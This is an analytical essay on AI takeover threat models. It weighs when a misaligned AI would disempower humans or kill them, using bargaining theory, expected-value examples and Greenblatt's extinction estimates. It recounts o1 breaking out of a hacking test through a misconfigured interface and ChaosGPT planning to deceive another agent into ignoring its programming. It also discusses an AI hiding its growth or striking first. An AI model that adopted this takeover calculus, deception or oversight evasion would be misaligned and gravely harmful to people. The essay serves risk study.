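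### A comparison with numbers

Here is an invented example. An AI has three options, and failure is worth 0 to it.

| Option | Chance of success | Value to the AI if it succeeds | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept a benign arrangement | Certain | 10 | 10 |
| Disempower humans without mass killing | 30% | 90 | 27 |
| Attempt an extinction-level attack | 15% | 100 | 15 |

If the AI can do without living humans, a successful attack is worth slightly more to it than a bloodless takeover, because survivors use resources and might rebel. But the attack is only half as likely to succeed, so the AI chooses the takeover. A human who values only the deaths would prefer the attack at any chance of success above zero, because the benign arrangement and the takeover are both worth nothing to him.

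Suppose that a new technology raises the attack's chance of success to 28 percent. The attack's expected value to the AI is then 28, which is more than 27, so the AI attacks too. The instrumental motive raises the threshold for attacking from zero to 27 percent, but it doesn't remove the danger. At 28 percent, an outside observer couldn't tell from the attack which motive was behind it.

Other changes to the numbers matter for policy:

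- Guarding against only the milder plan can make things worse. If better security cuts the chance of disempowerment from 30 percent to 16 percent, that option falls to 14.4, and the AI turns to the extinction-level attack even though the attack has become no easier. To make the benign arrangement its best option, people would have to get the chance of disempowerment to about 11 percent and the chance of a successful attack below 10 percent.
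- A cost for failure counts most against long shots. If failure is worth −20 instead of 0, disempowerment falls to 13 and the attack to −2. At −25 the benign arrangement beats both. Carlsmith mentions making failure worse for the AI as a possible tool, but urges great care with it on both ethical and practical grounds.
- A modest dislike of killing can decide between two plans that are about equally likely to work. If both had a 30 percent chance, the attack would be worth 30 and disempowerment 27. The AI would still choose disempowerment if its inhibition about mass killing took more than 10 points off the value of winning that way.

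The example favors disempowerment largely because it assumes that a bloodless takeover is twice as likely to succeed. This assumption has some basis, because an attacker who wants control can concentrate on governments, armies and data centers, while one who wants extinction must also reach people on remote islands. But a takeover also requires controlling billions of angry people. Where attack is much easier than defense, as in the single-rogue problem, killing them might be easier, though nobody has good estimates of how likely either approach is to succeed.

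### Why a settlement should beat a war

The benign option in the example was worth only 10, but two sides that can hurt each other can often agree on something better. Political scientists have studied the same problem among states, which go to war even though war destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or they can fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

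The result is quite general. Let the prize be worth 1, let p be the first side's chance of winning a war, and let c₁ and c₂ be the losses that fighting itself would cause each side. The first side prefers any share above p − c₁ to fighting, and the second prefers peace if the first side's share is below p + c₂. These limits are c₁ + c₂ apart, so whenever fighting causes losses, both sides would prefer some division of the prize to war. Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the prize and that neither likes to gamble for its own sake.

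The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied this model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because people don't bargain with the ants whose hills they step on. Under Fearon's formula, if a stronger AI has a 99 percent chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of 0.1 percent of the prize by fighting, it will reject any deal that leaves humans more than 1.1 percent. There is still a deal the AI would accept, and 1.1 percent of a very large prize might be plenty, but humans would have almost no way to make the AI honor it.

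Matthew Barnett, who has written widely on the economics of advanced AI, thinks most arguments about takeover greatly underestimate what an AI could gain peacefully. In a comment on Carlsmith's framework, he describes an AI that wins the right to own its labor, sells its services and lawfully buys a huge number of paperclips. He argues that a violent takeover would waste resources and could end with the AI permanently shut down, and that other AIs would fight back if its victory threatened their goals. Barnett adds that when takeover gets easier for an AI, compromise may also become more rewarding, so even modest drawbacks to violence could outweigh its benefits.

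He doesn't expect all AIs to unite against all humans, either. If wars of conquest happen, he thinks each side will probably include both humans and AIs. Carlsmith makes the related point that AIs with different values would have to share the winnings of a joint takeover. Anyone who predicts such an alliance should explain why its members would prefer it to a deal that left humans a real share of power.

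Barnett also notes that he doesn't fully share the values of almost anyone else on Earth, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. That is a good reply to the claim that different values are enough to cause a war, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because people need one another's work and live under laws that no single person is strong enough to overturn. When one human group has been far stronger than another and wanted its land, as in much of colonial history, the weaker group has often lost nearly everything.

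A lawful AI could also be deadly. Another commenter on Carlsmith's framework imagined AIs that persuade politicians to legalize the heat pollution from their factories, then spread those factories across the ocean floor until the oceans boil. Barnett would count that as violent and unlawful, at least if the AIs used bribes or if anyone tried to stop them. But he concedes that his argument doesn't cover a future in which people voluntarily hand control to AIs over time. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) even questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. Someone could accept his case against a war of extermination and still expect an outcome that most people would hate.

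### Why the two sides might fight anyway

If a deal better than war always exists, there must be some reason rational opponents fail to reach it. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. In the $100 game, if both players are certain of winning, each expects $80 from a war and won't accept less, so no split can satisfy both. Milder overconfidence needn't prevent a deal. If each player thought they had a 69 percent chance of winning, each would expect $49 from a war and could still agree to take $50.

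Talking doesn't necessarily solve this, because both sides have a reason to bluff, and revealing the source of one's strength can destroy it. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win and made no real concessions, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better information about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. An AI that had found a way out of its data center would face a similar problem, because showing people the security flaw would let them fix it.

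Goldstein expects this problem to be worse between humans and AIs than between states. Humans and AIs have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, and nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its scores on ability tests. The two sides might also analyze the same evidence differently. Many people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent, and so put their own chance of winning at 100 percent and see no reason to negotiate.

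Even two sides that agree about their relative strength may be unable to trust each other's promises. Suppose, in another invented case, that humans and an AI are dividing $100 a year for ten years. If they fight now, the winner takes all $1,000, the war costs each side $100, and the humans have an 80 percent chance of winning. War is then worth $700 to the humans and $100 to the AI. Both would do better by splitting the money peacefully, with $75 a year for the humans and $25 for the AI, or $750 and $250 in total. But suppose everyone knows that the humans' chance of winning will fall to 10 percent after the first year. A war would then cost the humans more than they could expect to gain, so the AI could stop paying them without being attacked. The most the humans can count on from peace is the first year's $100, which is less than the $700 they expect from war, so they attack now.

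In such a case, as Fearon points out, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept when it is weaker, and need not fear a later attack. The rising side can foresee this and may want to attack first or hide how fast it is growing, which affects whether an AI would strike early. Goldstein thinks the problem could be severe with AI, because its abilities grow with computing power and data, may jump suddenly, and could grow faster still once AIs improve AIs. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, since rational opponents may be able to keep adjusting a bargain if power shifts gradually. He proposes limiting the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out self-improvement. This fits his account of the problem, but companies that compete to build the most capable AI have strong reasons to do the opposite.

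Some bargains are hard to strike because the thing at stake is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. Both sides had wanted to avoid the war that followed. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in an agreement about an off switch. Whichever side concedes, whether the AI by accepting an off switch or humans by giving theirs up, will be weaker in every later negotiation.

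A large advantage from striking first can also rule out a stable peace. In the $100 game, no split is safe if attacking first instead of second raises a player's chance of winning by more than 40 percentage points, because that gain is worth more than the $40 that war costs the two sides combined. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been enough on its own to cause a war between states, because the states had been at peace with the same weapons before the crisis began. That history is less reassuring about AI, since a surprise pathogen release or a surprise shutdown of every data center might give a larger first-strike advantage than any army had in 1914.

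Goods that seem impossible to divide are a weaker explanation for conflict. Only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain, and an AI is either running or not, but opponents can still take turns, compensate the loser or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently drawn lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really commitment problems. Two sides that trusted each other to accept the result could draw lots for almost anything. Similarly, an AI facing shutdown might settle for its developer's promise to store it and run it again later, if it had reason to believe the promise.

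War doesn't have to end in extermination, even when bargaining fails. States at war have often spared cities and left certain weapons unused, partly because the enemy could answer in kind. Goldstein worries that these limits would not hold against AIs, which may have no cities or civilians of their own. AIs also can't catch a disease, so humans could not respond to a pathogen in kind. He suggests creating matching targets, for instance by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a cluster of AI computers, or by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. Without such targets, a war that an AI entered with limited aims could still escalate toward extinction, because the conflict might give neither side a reason to limit it.

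### Offering the AI something better

People can also make peace more attractive to the AI. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes doing this by giving AIs legal freedoms. He expects misaligned AIs to be too weak to take over the world at first, while their owners can modify them or shut them down at any time. That desperate position gives an AI reason to escape or to campaign for its freedom. If the law let it pursue its goals openly, it would have less reason to deceive anyone.

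Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law, humans and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. The two sides could then begin with small deals and repeat them, and each would lose all the later gains from trade if they went to war. They say that these rights are "not a panacea" and describe several ways in which catastrophic conflict could still happen. They also see the rights as a necessary basis for imposing legal duties on AIs, which makes some sense, since a court can't collect damages from an AI that owns nothing.

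One objection draws on Fearon's article, which describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a fair gunfight. Expecting to meet again doesn't make them trustworthy, because a dead man can't retaliate. Repeated trade therefore keeps the peace only if each side gains more from a living partner than from getting rid of a possible enemy. That condition is plausible while AIs depend on human work, but much less so if they stop needing it.

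Rights could also shift power, as the Finnish islands would have done. An AI that owns property can use it to buy computing power and be stronger in the next dispute. One reader of *Beyond Control*, an essay that defends AI rights as a kind of social contract, accepts that people should probably respect the autonomy of most thinking beings once they exist, but denies that this makes it wise to create them or to let them claim most of the reachable universe.

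Another worry is that bargaining with AIs because they might attack rewards dangerous behavior, and the same reasoning might justify bargaining with thieves. *Beyond Control* replies that governments refuse to bargain with thieves because governments are much stronger, and that they should bargain with thieves who were as strong as they are. It adds that an AI's preferences may matter morally as much as a human's. The practical part of this reply is sound, but it gives an AI a reason to look as dangerous as possible before negotiating, and even to threaten mass destruction.

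The value of any offer to an AI is also uncertain. One commenter on Carlsmith's framework puts the value of the best benign alternative very close to zero, because a misaligned AI's values might hardly overlap with ours and it would not believe a promise to share the future with it. The same commenter expects an AI under such pressure to choose plans that look benign and quietly improve its position. In the invented example, an offer worth 28 would be enough to keep the AI from trying to disempower humans today. If its chance of success later doubled to 60 percent, the offer would have to be worth more than 54, so humans may have to keep improving a deal that works at first.

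New ways of making binding promises might help with some of this. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 essay, suggests that advanced AIs may be able to bargain with each other using credible commitments that humans can't make. But if AIs could bind themselves to one another and not to us, they would find it easier to agree on a joint takeover than on a settlement that included people.

Deals and rights therefore look most useful for moderately capable AIs, which have some chance of seizing power but could well fail. The case for them is still theoretical, because nobody has made such a deal with an AI that could have taken over. A modest offer might still be worth making if it doesn't give the AI much power, because it only has to sway an AI that is nearly indifferent between cooperating and trying to seize power.

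### Why a bargain can't satisfy someone who wants the deaths

Fearon makes an exception for anyone who enjoys fighting "for its own sake", because war is not a waste for such a person. It isn't a waste for a terminal destroyer either. Even if he knew his opponent's strength exactly and trusted every promise, he would find no settlement better than everyone's death.

In Carlsmith's inequality, the destroyer puts no value on the benign alternative, has no inhibition about killing and doesn't mind failure, so S, I and F are all zero, and so is the lowest chance of success at which he would act. Someone who wanted the deaths but also loved his children, or feared prison, would have a higher threshold, and offers or threats might influence him. Even a pure destroyer might wait if a failed attempt now would ruin a better chance later. But that only delays him, and giving him money or legal freedoms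 in the meantime could help him pay for a laboratory.

People can keep the destroyer's chance of success at zero by denying him the weapon, catching him before he uses it, or building defenses that make it useless. These measures also reduce an AI's chance of success, but they don't have to work perfectly to deter it. In the invented example, a defense that held the attack's chance of success to 15 percent made the AI choose something else, while the destroyer would still have attacked.

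## The view that an indifferent AI would kill everyone anyway

An AI that is still competing for power has reasons to avoid a risky attack on humanity, but most of them depend on the possibility of losing, so they wouldn't restrain an AI that has already won. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, argue that such an AI would kill everyone without wanting to harm anybody. Soares gave a short version of the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), and the two later wrote a book about it, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

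Proponents of this view have a superintelligence in mind, not the roughly human-level opponent in Goldstein's model of war. People could therefore be right to expect bargains with early AIs and still be killed by a later one.

Some of their critics accept the core of the argument. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, agrees in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an AI with effectively all power and no reason to keep humans alive would end up killing everyone. But he doubts that an AI would be that indifferent, because keeping people alive would take almost none of its resources.

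### Threats, resources and side effects

According to a summary of his episode of the podcast Modern Wisdom, Yudkowsky described three ways this could happen, which differ in whether the AI needs people to die. People might die because they are a threat to the AI, because it has a use for the matter they are made of, or because its industry makes the planet unlivable.

People are a threat to an indifferent AI if they can still launch nuclear weapons or build a second superintelligence with different goals. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone closely enough to stop every attempt. MIRI's *The Problem* compares people who interfere with an AI's plans to a wall in the way of somebody pushing a ball uphill. On this view, the AI would kill people deliberately, as a means of preventing them from building a rival.

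One commenter on Soares's post thinks guarding humans would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources, since even several superintelligent guards per person would not use much energy compared with that person's own body. This is a good reply for an AI with machines all over the solar system, but it is less convincing for one that has only recently taken over and has just a few factories.

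The AI might also want what people are made of or live on. Soares points out that plants and animals store energy. If I remember correctly, he estimates that burning a square meter of the living world would release about ten times the energy that the same area collects from a day of sunlight. The Sun has far more energy, but an AI could use both. In this case the AI wants the material and has no interest in the deaths, so it would be just as satisfied if people could somehow give up their atoms and go on living. But if it kills people first so that they can't defend their farmland, their deaths are a means again.

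An AI could also kill people through side effects, without any contact with them. An industry that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, and nearly all the energy it uses ends up as heat, so factories that build more factories could eventually boil the oceans. Or the AI could surround the Sun with energy collectors, and the Earth would freeze. These deaths would serve no purpose, and the AI, like the tactical bomber, would merely fail to avoid them. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources, which includes both taking useful material and causing these side effects.

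### Why the AI would not stop at a few factories

All of this assumes that the AI keeps expanding. An AI content with a small data center would not need to boil anything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer, and he doubts that a system could do that without being very persistent.

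His example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a hacking test before its release, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test. It used the interface to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence that an AI would want a whole star, since nothing in the account suggests that o1 wanted anything more once it had the text. Yudkowsky argues more broadly that an AI's goals will probably have many parts, and that more energy will always satisfy at least one of them slightly better. As in the single-rogue problem, one ambitious AI could be enough, even if the others are modest. The others might try to stop it,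 though, as Barnett expects.

The benefits of trade do not guarantee that an indifferent AI would spare people. Economists have known for two centuries that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, a result called comparative advantage. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45. But this assumes that both countries go on existing and keep what they own. It doesn't show that Sylvania's work is worth more to Freedonia than Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

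He is right about the theorem, but its relevance depends on how long an AI would need human work. He and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that a superintelligence would hardly need human work.

### What it would cost to spare people

An AI that wants as much of the universe as possible would lose some of it by delaying, because the universe is expanding and galaxies keep moving permanently beyond the reach of its probes. But the loss is tiny compared with everything it could still get. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually use.

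In the discussion below his post, Greenblatt describes how this might work. The AI would expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause until everyone was safely inside, then resume and ruin the rest of the planet. Leaving the Earth habitable would delay the AI longer, but he still expects the delay to be less than three years, and probably less than one. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources.

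The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar argument two years earlier, in a comment on Soares's post. He guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would readily spend far more than that to protect the environment, treat fictional characters well or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano argued that even a very slight preference about whether humans live or die would outweigh such a small gain from killing them. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance closer to 50 percent than 99 percent.

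Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would lose little by sparing us but denies that this makes us safer. The Earth receives about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for us would give up that share of its energy. Bernard Arnault, a businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, would give up the same share of his money if he gave a stranger $77. He can easily afford it, but he won't do it unless he wants to. An AI that did want to keep us alive could do so even in a much smaller solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth alone.

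So the two sides agree about the price. They disagree about whether a misaligned AI would have any wish to pay it.

### Whether it would care even slightly

In a follow-up Q&A for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. But he thinks making it care even that little is as hard as making it care completely. He compares this to writing a program that is usually the old operating system DOS but turns into Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

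The comparison works well if developers have to build in concern for humans deliberately, but less well if some concern appears by accident. Greenblatt thinks it reasonably likely that commercial AI training will produce a slight preference for respecting what existing people want, even if nobody makes a serious effort to align the AI. Christiano argues that preferences form in messy ways, and that an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilization that made it. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident it wouldn't.

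Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that caring a little is not enough if the AI cares in the wrong way. An AI that had a preference for "free people getting what they want", and spent a billionth of the universe on it, might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes because there are so many of them. Its other preferences would also interfere. People who love nature might still get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked humans might similarly want to change them.

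Most of these futures are horrible, but in several of them people are still alive. The argument is therefore a better reason not to expect a good future than to expect extinction. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as death. Soares, answering Christiano, said he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he would count replacing us with an improved imitation as killing us. Greenblatt also counts some alterations as death, including any that make someone an extremely different person without their informed consent, so his lower figures don't come simply from counting such people as survivors.

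A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that a billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy, which the AI could turn into an enormous amount of whatever it likes best. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of his money on apples. In the same way, an AI with a mild preference for living humans might always find something better to do with the galaxy.

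Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent gives a small share of what it has to a cause however rich it becomes. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. But he conceded that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to spare anyone. Nobody knows which kind of caring a superintelligence would have. The language models whose grasp of morality impressed Thorstad provide some evidence that it would care in some way, but those models have never had to give up vast resources to spare people.

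An AI might also keep humans alive because it expects others to reward it for doing so. Greenblatt mentions aliens it could meet later and acausal trade, in which parties that never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. This is extremely speculative, but he considers it a more important reason for survival than the AI's own kindness. Soares thinks it possible that an AI would store copies of people's minds and sell them to aliens, but he expects most versions of this to involve something most people would call death.

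### When slight concern is not enough

An AI that cared slightly about humans might still kill nearly everyone, for example because it was impatient. A month's delay is a tiny loss only for an AI that values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. If it instead valued everything 1 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08 percent of all it hoped to gain, roughly 800,000 times more than a billionth. Slight concern for humans would not come close to outweighing that loss.

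Greenblatt points out that the same impatience would make a takeover less likely. An AI that discounted the future so heavily would gain less from ruling the universe and have more reason to accept a deal that gave it what it wanted soon.

Competition between AIs could be more dangerous for humans. If several AIs are racing to claim resources, delaying a few days to spare humans would barely reduce the total that AIs obtain, but a single competitor that delayed could lose much of its share. Each might prefer to spare humans but not do so because it would fall behind. Christiano considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid this by all agreeing to slow down, much as countries might agree to limit pollution.

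Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI would probably gain a decisive lead. This is slightly awkward for his position, since an AI with no rivals would give up less by sparing humanity than one with rivals would, so his case relies almost entirely on the AI not caring about us. Barnett expects humans to find allies in a world of many competing AIs, but that is also the world where a well-meaning AI would be least able to wait for us.

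An AI might also never get around to acting on a very small priority. People and organizations are bad at acting on such priorities when they are unrelated to their main work, even if they would take few resources, because somebody has to spend time arranging it. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely for an AI that can manage an industrial expansion across the solar system.

### How Greenblatt gets to 50 percent

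Greenblatt has given numerical estimates for most of these possibilities, based on his own judgment, in notes he calls low-effort and very speculative. The estimates all assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over. Extinction here means that every human dies as a result of the takeover within 300 years.

He begins with industrial expansion. He estimates about an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep humans alive, from its own preferences or from trade. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a slight reason isn't enough, because of impatience, competition or neglect. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, so people survive the expansion in roughly 70 percent of cases. He raises that to about 75 percent because the AI might care much more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly. In the remaining 25 percent a large fraction of people die, and in 15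 percent everybody does.

He then adds two other causes of death. The AI may actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, which he thinks unlikely. Killing people may also help the AI take over or stay in power.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| Active wish to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
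| The takeover itself | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row applies only if industrial expansion does not cause extinction. Adding the chances of extinction gives 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. (Treating the three causes as independent gives between 22 and 23 percent, but the inputs are too rough for that to matter.)

In the other 75 percent of cases, he estimates that about 35 percent of people die on average. He doesn't show how he got this number, but we can roughly reconstruct it. His figures imply that expansion kills about 16 percent of people on average when it doesn't cause extinction. The takeover kills about a fifth when it leaves survivors. Together they kill about a third, and active wishes to kill add a little more. Thirty-five percent of 75 percent is about 26 percent, and adding the 25 percent from extinction gives his overall estimate that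 about half of all people die.

That half is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity will survive. It also depends heavily on trade. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough on its own at about 35 percent, and the chance that trade would give it enough reason at about 75 percent, provided that it cares about acausal trade at all. If we ignored trade and replaced his 85 percent with 35, people would survive the expansion in only about 30 percent of cases, and the chance that many die from it would rise from 25 percent to about 70. Someone who finds deals with unseen aliens hard to take seriously should therefore be much more pessimistic than he is.

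His own estimates have also changed. In an early comment on Soares's post, he put the chance that an AI takeover kills more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent. He later lowered this to about a third, then to 20 percent. After publishing his 2025 estimate, he became more pessimistic again and raised the chance that most people die from industrial expansion to about 35 percent. He changed his mind after more thought and discussion, not because of any experiment.

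### Other people's numbers

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Their figure includes the chance that a takeover happens at all, while Greenblatt's 25 percent is the chance that a takeover, if it happens, kills everyone. If extinction comes only through a takeover, their estimate of that second chance must be at least as high as their overall figure, which puts it at least 65 percentage points above Greenblatt's.

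One reader of Greenblatt's essay shared many of his intuitions but put the chance that the AI would have even a slight reason to keep people alive at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Most of that came from possible trade with aliens, and only about 1 percent from preferences the AI picked up in training. The reader argued that if training had gone well enough to make an AI care about actual humans, it would probably have gone well enough to prevent the takeover.

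Another reader expected deaths to be either very few or nearly total. The reader gave a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent of people, and an 8 percent chance of anything in between. The reader compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. People would also fight back if the oceans began to heat up, so the AI would either lose or have to kill the rest of them. Deaths can also rise very suddenly once hospitals, power grids and armies fail.

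The airliner comparison is weak because, unlike a falling plane, an AI can aim for a particular outcome. The argument about resistance is stronger. Greenblatt's estimate includes cases where industrial growth kills a large fraction of people as a side effect and the rest survive, and it is hard to imagine the survivors tolerating that unless they were already powerless. But an AI strong enough to make them powerless could also put them in shelters.

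The same reader calculated that about 89 percent of people would die in a takeover. Averaging over all the reader's outcomes gives only about 33 percent, so the 63 percent chance of very few deaths apparently covers cases in which no takeover happens. The other 37 percent consists of a 29 percent chance of near-total death and an 8 percent chance of something in between. If half of all people die in the in-between cases, the average given a takeover is 33 divided by 37, or about 89 percent. This reader's view of what happens in a takeover is therefore much closer to that of Yudkowsky and Soares than to Greenblatt's.

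Greenblatt doubts that such moderate disagreements should change what anyone does, because humanity would lose its future even in a takeover that left everyone alive. Soares likewise says he cares mostly about that future and has not thought much about who would survive. A commenter on his post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that telling them they will almost certainly die would be misleading if the real chance is much lower. That seems right, and a 25 percent chance of extinction after a takeover would be alarming enough without exaggeration.

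### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

A more powerful AI would not necessarily kill more people during the takeover itself. An AI that was far ahead of humanity could easily disarm every government and guard every person, so killing them would hardly improve its chances. An AI that was only slightly ahead would still be vulnerable to missile strikes, sabotage and the construction of a rival AI, and a pandemic could remove all those threats at once. Greenblatt therefore expects a larger share of people to die if the AIs that take over are less powerful, and Christiano made the same point about weak AIs in 2023.

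A weak AI would kill people as a means of winning, while a very strong one would be more likely to kill them as a side effect of what it built after winning. Even slight concern for humans might be enough to prevent those side effects, but it would do little to restrain the weak AI, because killing people might noticeably raise its chance of success. In Carlsmith's terms, the weak AI would need a strong inhibition about killing.

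Mass killing could also backfire on a weak AI by uniting people against it and driving away any human allies. Greenblatt observes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless because avoiding bloodshed is the plotters' best strategy, and he thinks something similar could be true for AI. Some readers objected that coup leaders want subjects to rule and other countries to trade with, while an AI might want neither. He answered that rulers who live off oil or minerals need very few of their citizens. That comparison also has limits, because even those rulers need foreign buyers.

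It is also unclear how much an AI would gain from each additional death. Killing 30 percent of people might bring down governments and armies just as effectively as killing 90 percent. One commenter on Greenblatt's post worried that a misaligned AI could set off a nuclear war by hacking a system or faking an order. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. An AI that wanted to paralyze its opponents might settle for that, but a human who wanted to kill everyone would not.

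This complicates the case for keeping AIs weak. In another invented example, better security halves the chance of a takeover from 40 percent to 20 percent, but the AIs that still succeed have to fight harder, so they kill 60 percent of people on average instead of 40. The expected share of humanity killed falls from 16 percent to 12 percent. Security still saves lives, but fewer than the halved chance of takeover would suggest. The example also leaves out failed attempts, which Greenblatt warns could kill many people too. If many different rogue AIs are at large, it is more likely that a pandemic would help at least one of them.

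## The view that an AI could want destruction for its own sake

Most arguments about what a misaligned AI would do to people assume that it wouldn't want to kill them as an end in itself. Greenblatt allowed for an AI that actively wanted to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, but put the chance of extinction from that cause at only 4 percent.

That figure could be too low. A person might deliberately give an AI a destructive goal, or training might make an AI hostile by accident. Either would greatly weaken most of the reasons for expecting disempowerment instead of extinction, because those reasons assume the AI would prefer something else to destruction.

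### When a person supplies the goal

In April 2023, somebody set up a program called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It was a version of Auto-GPT, which takes a goal from a user, has a language model break it into steps and then carries them out. According to Vice's *Someone asked an autonomous AI to destroy humanity*, ChaosGPT searched the web for "most destructive weapons", found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It enlisted a second AI agent to research weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive the second agent and tell it to ignore its programming. When this didn't work, it went back to searching.

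The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* pointed out that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to use a dangerous weapon, and that the worst it could do was post a tweet. But it also treated the episode as a warning about individual bad actors. AI agents have become far more capable since 2023, so ChaosGPT's failure is no longer very reassuring.

ChaosGPT's user supplied its goal, and the AI reasoned only about the means. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* quotes a message in which it said it wanted to find weapons "so that I can plan how to use them to achieve my goals". It would presumably have planned for a harmless goal in the same way. A more capable user and AI of this kind would combine a goal that no bargain could satisfy with the AI's skill and patience.

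A powerful and obedient AI could carry out a destructive order even if the user who gave it didn't seriously mean it. ChaosGPT was probably a stunt, since whoever ran it put a video of it on YouTube.

Whether the AI itself wants destruction for its own sake depends on how it came to have the goal. If it is following instructions, it kills as a means of obeying, and it should stop if the user changes his mind. If somebody has trained it to want everyone dead, the goal is its own. Like the chess robot that resists being made to care about checkers, it would have a reason to stop its maker from changing it, and even a repentant maker might be unable to call it off.

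The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone to build one and explicitly give it the goal of destroying humanity or part of it. He says people might do this because of hatred, anger at injustice or a psychotic episode, among other reasons. A publicly available recipe for a powerful AI could give such people the means they generally lack now. A user could state the goal in ordinary language, and the AI could then look for ways to kill everyone.

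Bengio contrasts deliberate destruction with cases where nobody wants a catastrophe. An AI asked to fix climate change might design a virus to kill people because humans are the main obstacle. Or an AI might learn to tamper with its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading, and then do anything necessary to keep the reward coming. In both cases, the deaths are a means to another goal. He finds the deliberate route the simplest to understand, since one or a few genocidal people would be enough.

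This is the single-rogue problem with an AI as the weapon, though the rogue's AI might face stronger ones run by governments and companies. Bengio's scenario is most worrying if the attacker can get a model as good as the defenders' and remove its safeguards. He notes that people found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within a few months of its release.

### Who intends the killing

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort possible catastrophes by who, if anyone, intends to kill. They illustrate each of their five categories with a story:

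- Nobody: machines gradually come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable, and most people starve.
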